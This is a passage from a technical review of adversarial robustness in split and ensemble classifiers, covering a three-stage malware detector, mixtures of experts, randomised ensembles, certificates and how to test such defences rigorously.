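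Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a weaker effect of data. Across 36 image models, ten times more training data was associated with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, and ten times more parameters with a drop of about 13.4 points. The most robust model was trained on a carefully selected dataset and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as much data. But the attacks made visible changes of unlimited size, such as geometric masks, and hardly any of the models had been trained to resist attacks. The results therefore provide little evidence about how much data a specialist needs to withstand small perturbations.

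### A malware detector in three stages

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, tested narrower training in a complete system. Their detector has three stages:

1. A list of signatures flags known malware and clears known Windows files.
2. A file model, built from decision trees, estimates from the file's contents and structure how likely it is to be malware.
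3. A behaviour model, a neural network, reads a report of what the program did when run in an emulator.

In the standard design, the file model can flag a file as malware but can't clear it, so every file it doesn't flag goes to the behaviour model. Checking a file this way takes at least four seconds on average, about ten times as long as in most of the other designs. A faster version lets the file model clear files as well. It clears a file if the estimated probability of malware is at most δ, flags it if the probability is at least 1 − δ, and passes on only the files in between. With δ = 0.037, the behaviour model receives only files with an estimated probability between 3.7% and 96.3%.

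The same rule can reduce the training data. The file model doesn't need to learn from files that the signatures already settle, and the behaviour model doesn't need those that the file model settles. This saves a lot of time, because running a file in the emulator takes about eight seconds, and preparing the full training set takes up most of the 100 or more hours needed to train the larger versions.

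Ponte and colleagues compared the standard design with three others, each at 12 values of δ, for a total of 37 configurations.

| Design | Can the file model clear files? | Training files for the file model | Training reports for the behaviour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| Early clearing | Yes | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| Early clearing, narrower file model | Yes | 79,319 | 67,611 |
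| Early clearing, both models narrower | Yes | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461 |

Ponte and colleagues attacked the detector with 700 malware samples, 100 from each of seven families. They considered four cases, in which the attacker knew nothing about the detector, only the signatures, only the file model, or both. They made evasive versions of each sample using the stages the attacker knew, or a substitute for the file model, and tested them on the whole detector. A sample counted as missed if any of its versions evaded the detector.

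### What the narrower versions lost

Narrow training seemed to reduce accuracy very little on ordinary files. With the largest δ, the version with two narrower models detected about 96% of malware and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless files, even though its behaviour model was trained on only 3,373 reports.

Under attack, the standard design was the most robust at almost every level of attacker knowledge, and tied with the other leading systems when the attacker knew only the file model. Designs with early clearing came next at moderate values of δ, whether or not they used the narrower file model. The designs with two narrower models were the least robust. In the one of these with the largest δ, the behaviour model stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two stages.

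Much of the detector's robustness came from the signatures, a component that doesn't learn, and this protection was much weaker when attackers knew the list. In the standard design, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did.

Narrower training and early clearing are separate changes, and the four designs partly separate their effects. The first two have identical models, so training data can't explain the difference between them. With δ around 0.003, early clearing alone cost little robustness. A much larger δ is riskier because the attacker only has to make the file model confident that a file is harmless, and the behaviour model then never sees it. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the faster rule also changes how certain the file model must be before it flags a file.)

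The other steps in the table reduce the training data but keep the clearing rule and model design the same. Training both models narrowly did more harm than early clearing alone, but the harm was limited at moderate δ. On average, the detection rate of the best version with two narrower models was less than ten percentage points below that of the standard design.

It's harder to say why the most specialised version did so badly. Increasing δ leaves the behaviour model with fewer training reports, but it also sends fewer attacks to that model, which can't stop attacks it never receives. The breakdown by stage covers only five of the 37 systems and leaves out the most useful comparison, a detector with the same large δ and a fully trained behaviour model.

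The smaller training sets also contained different kinds of files. Ponte and colleagues could have separated the effect of specialisation from the effect of having less data by training the same behaviour model on 3,373 randomly chosen reports. If that model stopped more attacks, the narrow selection would be the cause. If it did equally badly, having less data would be the more likely cause.

The selection itself could plausibly make evasion easier. The file model easily recognises most ordinary malware, so a behaviour model trained only on the remaining files learns little about it. If an attacker disguises ordinary malware enough to make the file model unsure, the file passes to a behaviour model trained on few examples like it. A behaviour model trained on all the files has a better chance of recognising what the program does, but it added only a little protection in these tests.

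These figures probably make every design look harder to evade than it is. Ponte and colleagues didn't attack the behaviour model directly, and they didn't optimise attacks against the whole detector because each attempt would have had to wait for the emulator. They also didn't use adversarial training, so their tests can't show how much data a robustly trained specialist would need.

An earlier study by the same group, *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025), tested file models trained only on files that signatures had left undecided. Combined with the signatures, these models were more robust than models trained on all the files. But the comparison models were used without signatures, so the test gives no reason to think that the narrower training itself helped. Ponte and colleagues attribute the gain to the signatures, partly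 because some of the attackers' changes accidentally triggered them.

### How far the lesson applies to mixtures of experts

A pipeline like this resembles a mixture with hard routing, because the file model's score decides whether the behaviour model runs. An attacker can exploit that decision by keeping a file away from a stage that would catch it or by sending it to one that wasn't trained for it. The reachable-expert condition applies in both cases.

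Experts in a mixture usually receive the same kind of input and work as alternatives, while the stages of the malware detector examine different evidence in a fixed order. The detector's file model both routes and classifies inputs, so fooling it can end the whole process. Its behaviour model specialises in whatever the file model finds difficult, whereas an expert in a mixture usually handles a group of similar inputs, which may be easy or hard. The exact losses in the malware tests therefore don't apply to mixtures, but the mismatch between ordinary and attacked inputs can arise in both. Too little data per expert may also be why adding experts eventually weakened the mixtures in *Robust Experts*.

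A designer can also train specialists on all the data and still run them on only some inputs. In the early-clearing design, both models learned from all the available data, but the behaviour model ran only on uncertain files. Ponte and colleagues recommend this version, with δ at about 0.003, when computation is plentiful for training but scarce in use. At that setting, it was nearly as robust as the standard design and much faster.

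## Do the measured gains survive stronger attacks?

Many of the gains reported for split classifiers were measured with PGD, an attack that needs useful gradients. Hard routing can make the gradients misleading, so a split classifier may score well only because PGD missed adversarial examples that exist.

### How routing misleads the gradient

In a smooth mixture, the gradient of the output has two parts:

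∇F(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) ∇fᵢ(x) + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ∇aᵢ(x)

The first sum covers changes in the experts' outputs and the second covers changes in the router's weights. Under top-1 routing, the chosen expert has a weight of 1 and the others have 0. A tiny change to the input almost never alters these weights, so the second sum vanishes and only one term remains:

∇F(x) = ∇fₖ(x)

where k is the chosen expert. The gradient therefore contains nothing about how to change the routing, or about what the other experts would answer. With top-2 routing it covers two experts, but still leaves out the rest.

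Suppose expert A labels a photograph "cat" and would switch to "dog" after six PGD steps in one direction. If the fourth step makes the router pick expert B, the attack then follows B's gradient, and the first four steps may have done nothing to weaken B's answer. A few steps later the router may return to A, which can waste the steps aimed at B. Some perturbation within the budget may well keep the router on A and change the answer to "dog", but the gradient does not help PGD stay on A.

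### PGD and AutoAttack on an undefended mixture

Zhang and colleagues tested mixtures of four experts that had no adversarial training. The table shows accuracy in percent under perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on TinyImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.14 | 82.05 |
| PGD on the whole mixture | 52.54 | 34.53 |
| AutoAttack on the whole mixture | 14.25 | 14.24 |
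| AutoAttack aimed at the experts | 2.95 | 26.11 |

Judged by PGD alone, the CIFAR-10 mixture looks about as robust as many adversarially trained networks, although it wasn't trained to resist attacks. AutoAttack found working perturbations for at least 38% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 20% of the TinyImageNet images on which PGD had failed.

The gap shows that PGD was too weak, but routing may not be the only reason. AutoAttack also uses different loss functions and step sizes, and Zhang and colleagues report only its combined result. Running both attacks on a single undefended expert would help isolate the effect of routing. The effect probably also depends on the design. In the vision transformers of Puigcerver and colleagues, replacing PGD with AutoPGD raised the error by only about one point.

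AutoAttack also missed some successful perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the version aimed at the experts reduced accuracy to 2.95%, so the mixture's true robust accuracy can't be higher than that. This version keeps the routing weights from the clean image while it searches, so it attacks the same expert throughout. On TinyImageNet it was weaker than the other version, perhaps because the router more often sent the perturbed images to an expert that classified them correctly. Neither version can replace the other, so a careful test would count an image as robust only if the mixture classifies it correctly under both.

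AutoAttack's gradient-free part tries random changes and keeps those that help, so jumps in the output don't misdirect it, but it can still run out of tries before it succeeds. AutoAttack also has no objective for the router, unlike the joint attack on video mixtures. Zhang and colleagues describe running AutoAttack for 50 steps with the same step size as PGD. AutoAttack's own PGD versions normally set their step sizes automatically, so this may have been a weaker form of the attack.

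An attack on a smooth average of the experts still left the CIFAR-10 mixture with 46.0% accuracy. The average has no jumps, but it is not the function the mixture computes. The same problem affects tests of systems that choose their experts at random.

### The argument for choosing at random

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) argues for defending with random choices, which an attacker can't control. It treats evasion as a game in which a defender picks a classifier and an attacker then picks the perturbations. The best attack on a fixed classifier moves inputs near the decision boundary to the other side. The defender's best reply is to change the labels in the region where those inputs land, but this creates a new boundary with new inputs near it. Pinot and colleagues proved that no pair of fixed strategies is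 stable if the attacker is penalised even slightly for changing inputs.

They illustrate the alternative with a small example in which an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which protects five of them but exposes four others, leaving seven vulnerable points. If the defender instead tosses a coin to choose between the original classifier and the best reply to attacks on it, two of the eight points stay fully exposed, while attacks on the other six succeed half the time. Attacks on three new points also succeed half the time, so the expected number of successes is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

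Their theorem generalises the example to any fixed classifier. Randomly mixing it, in some proportion, with the classifier that best counters its optimal attack improves worst-case performance. In practice, nobody can compute the optimal attack or the best counter exactly for a neural network. Pinot and colleagues approximated them by adversarially training one network, then training a second on the perturbed images that the first misclassified. At test time, the system used the first network 80% of the time and the second 20%.

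On CIFAR-10, this pair kept 55% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40% and 26%. The pair's clean accuracy was two to three points lower. Pinot and colleagues adapted PGD to the random choice, but they warned that the defence had no certified guarantee and that better attacks might appear.

### An attack on one model at a time

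Pinot and colleagues ran PGD on the average loss of their two networks, which they could calculate exactly because there were only two possible choices. This was by then a standard way to adapt an attack to a randomised defence. An earlier defence had randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its inventors tested an attack on a small set of fixed random patterns and said that attacking many more was computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes how an attack on the average over all the random choices got past this defence.

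Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that averaging can itself send the attack in the wrong direction. For linear classifiers, the gradient of the average loss is a weighted sum of the classifiers' own gradients, so PGD in effect attacks a blended classifier that the system never uses. Suppose two classifiers have gradients at right angles, and fooling either one takes an ℓ2 change of size 1. With a budget of 1.2, an attacker can fool one of them and make the system wrong half the time. But a step of 1.2 along the average direction moves the input only 0.85 towards each boundary and fools neither. If the gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel out, and the attack may not change the input at all.

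Their own attack, ARC, goes through the models one at a time, starting with the one the system is most likely to choose. For each model, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and adds to the current perturbation a change that would cross that boundary. It keeps the addition only if the system's expected accuracy doesn't rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for binary linear classifiers, ARC always finds a working perturbation if one exists and every classifier labels the clean input correctly. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but the tests on them were decisive. The table shows accuracy in percent for pairs trained with Pinot and colleagues' method. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

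| Dataset | Single network, PGD | Random pair, averaged PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

Under averaged PGD, each pair appears 11 to 15 points more robust than the single network, but under ARC, a stronger attack, every pair is less robust than that network. The best policy was to use only the adversarially trained network.

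More computation didn't make averaged PGD a stronger attack. With ten random restarts, the CIFAR-10 pair's accuracy was 62.95%, slightly above the 61.10% from a single run. The attack keeps the perturbation with the highest average loss, which is often not the one that fools the most models. A test can therefore be weak even with many steps and restarts.

ARC also did well against models that are rarely fooled by perturbations made for one another. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three networks from an earlier defence that trains models to have different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on perturbations made for the others, but had no robustness to perturbations made for itself. When one of the three was chosen at random, accuracy was 43.4% under averaged PGD and 14.9% under ARC. An accuracy of 14.9% means that, on average, more than 2.5 of the three networks were wrong on each perturbed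 image. So one perturbation can fool several models at once even when perturbations made for just one of them rarely transfer to the others.

### When random choice helps

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two models is more robust than the better model alone. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each model. Let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either model but has no single perturbation that fools both. Random choice helps if and only if

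P > |η₁ − η₂|

In that case, the best policy is always an even split, and the attacker's success rate is

½ (η₁ + η₂ − P)

For example, if an attacker can fool each model on half the inputs and P is 20%, the success rate falls from 50% to 40%. The condition is very hard to meet if the models differ a lot in robustness. In the CIFAR-10 pair above, the first network fails on about 54% of images and the second on practically all of them, so P would have to exceed 46%. This means that on about 84% of the images where an attacker can fool the first network, there would have to be no single perturbation that fools both.

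With M equally robust models, choosing one at random can at best cut the attacker's success rate to 1/M of its original value. To get closer to this limit, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained models in sequence. Each new model starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on perturbations computed against the whole group. The method, BARRE, then recalculates how often to use each model.

Under ARC, four ResNet-18 networks trained this way kept 52.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a real but small gain over the 48.7% for one adversarially trained network. The theoretical limit for four networks that are each as robust as the single one is about 87%, so perturbations must usually fool several of them at once. Choosing at random among four networks that were adversarially trained separately already gave 51.4%, so the new method added less than a point.

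The random system runs only one network per image. An ensemble that averaged four networks from another method was equally robust, at 52.2%, but needed four times the computation. The random system still has to train and store all four of its networks.

These models all learn the whole task, so the results are weak evidence about specialists. Choosing randomly among specialists would often send a photograph of a cat to an expert on vehicles. The figures also apply only to a single attempt per image. If the system makes a new random choice each time, a perturbation that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of working at least once in three attempts.

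### A game between defences and attacks

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2025) mixes entire defences instead of similar networks. Its eight CIFAR-10 models include adversarially trained networks, models that apply random image transformations, and spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses. Perturbations transferred poorly between some of them. For example, two adversarially trained models were more than 99% accurate on images perturbed to fool one of the random-transformation models.

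Their method, GaME, tabulates the accuracy of every allowed group of defences under every attack in a fixed set. It then calculates how often to use each group to maximise accuracy under the worst attack in the set. The members of the chosen group vote. In the most successful version, the system refuses to answer if classes tie for the most votes, and a refusal on a perturbed image counts as a success.

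GaME's robustness was 18 percentage points higher than the best single defence's on CIFAR-10 and 27 points higher on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it lost 7.2 points of clean accuracy. Much of the advantage seems to come from refusals. Mahmood and colleagues averaged clean and robust accuracy on TinyImageNet and got 47.3% for the best single defence, 49.3% for GaME with ordinary voting and 56.6% for GaME with refusals.

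In these tests, the attacker had to use the same attack on every image. When the attacker could pick the best attack for each image, the average measure for the version with refusals fell from 88.6% to 76.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.6% to 46.8% on TinyImageNet. GaME still beat ensembles that gave every defence equal weight. But Mahmood and colleagues left single defences out of this harder test, on the grounds that they aren't usually evaluated that way, so the results don't show whether mixing still helped.

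A more serious gap is that no attack targeted three or more defences together, although up to eight could vote. For CIFAR-10, the attack set contained 64 attacks, one on each of the eight defences and two on each of the 28 pairs. All the attacks used gradients. The calculated probabilities are optimal only against attacks in the table, and an attack on the whole group could do considerably more damage. Each result also rests on only 200 perturbed images, but the margin of error, around six points, is too small to explain an 18-point gain.

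### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks because it is a proof that, for one input, no perturbation within a stated limit changes the classifier's answer. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, and it doesn't cover perturbations beyond that limit.

Zhang and colleagues derived such a bound for their dual model, in which the robust mixture has weight α and the standard mixture has the rest:

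ε = min over k of [ α · mₖ − (1 − α) ] / [ α Σᵢ ( 2rᵢ + aᵢ(x)(Lᵢ,ᵧ + Lᵢ,ₖ) ) ]

Here mₖ is the robust mixture's lead for the correct class y over class k, and rᵢ is the router's sensitivity for expert i. The two L terms are that expert's Lipschitz constants for classes y and k. The bound omits the standard mixture's sensitivity because it already assumes that an attacker fully controls that mixture's output.

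The paper gives no numerical budgets, but under its formula they would probably be tiny for ordinary networks. Suppose a robust mixture alone, with one expert and no router term, has some point in the input space where a change of 1/255 per pixel can move the probabilities of both classes between 0 and 1. Both Lipschitz constants are then at least 255, so even an input with the largest possible lead, 1, would get a guaranteed budget of at most 1/510, a sixteenth of the usual 8/255. At α = 0.7, the dual model's budget would be another 43% smaller.

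Training for certification helps, but the budgets remain small. Prach and Lampert's certified results on CIFAR-10 used an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. Shifting every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of 1.74, about 12 times that budget.

Hard routing needs a different kind of certificate, because a router that switches abruptly between experts has no finite Lipschitz constant. A designer can prove that the router's choice doesn't change within one perturbation budget and that the chosen expert's answer doesn't change within another. The mixture is then certified up to the smaller budget. Alternatively, a designer can certify that every reachable expert gives the same answer. Certifying only the expert that runs isn't enough, as Mangal and colleagues showed by attacking certified cascades.

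Choosing a member model at random guarantees only that robust accuracy is at least the members' average. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that averaging the models' scores doesn't guarantee even the accuracy of the least robust member. Suppose two models are each right on a different half of the inputs and wrong with great confidence on the other half. Averaging their scores can then give the wrong answer on every input, while random choice is right half the time. But the guarantee for random choice depends on how robust the members are, and an attack can only estimate that if they haven't been certified.

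### A yardstick for large claims

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and accepts results from stronger or adaptive attacks. It excludes randomised classifiers and those with zero gradients because its standard test would be unreliable for them. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table for the 8/255 budget as it stood in about 2024. The top two entries had about 93% accuracy on clean images and kept 71.07% and 70.69% under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% under attack later in 2024.

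These are very large dense networks trained on a lot of data. The top two are wide 70-layer networks, each trained on 50 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. A network of the second entry's type has roughly 270 million parameters, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million. A mixture of four ResNet-18 experts would probably score much lower even if splitting helped, so a lower score is not evidence against splitting.

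The leaderboard is more useful for spotting implausibly high claims. Zhang and colleagues' jointly trained dual model, made of two mixtures of ResNet-18 experts, kept 74.6% accuracy under PGD. That would have matched the best dense networks, but accuracy fell to 45.6% when AutoAttack was applied to the model's standard half. GaME's robustness of about 88% on CIFAR-10 is well above that of any of the dense networks, but this figure counts refusals as successes and comes from a narrower set of attacks.

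### What a convincing test needs

The attacker should target the whole system, including the router or voting rule and any option to refuse. Researchers can try several attacks, some that fix the routing during the search and some that let it change, and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. They should also run the same attacks on a copy of the system without adversarial training. If that copy keeps half its accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, as the undefended mixture did under PGD, the attacks are probably too weak to provide much evidence about the defended system.

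At least one attack should steer the router while pushing the chosen expert towards a wrong answer. It should try steering inputs to each expert, because the one with the lowest router score isn't necessarily the weakest. For a system that chooses a member at random, the equivalent is an attack like ARC, which looks for a perturbation that fools as many members as possible.

A gradient-free attack is also necessary, because it uses only the system's outputs and can cross jumps in them that mislead PGD. Researchers should report its result separately and check whether more tries lower the accuracy further. If it beats a gradient attack that had full access to the model, the gradients are probably misleading. If it finds no new successful attacks, this is only weak evidence of robustness, because random search is inefficient in thousands of dimensions.

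The test also needs dense baselines matched to the split system in computation and in parameters, and trained with the same loss and attack for roughly as long. An apparent advantage can disappear in this comparison even when the attacks are sound. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that a larger network with ordinary adversarial training could match the robustness of a leading type of averaged ensemble using the same amount of computation.
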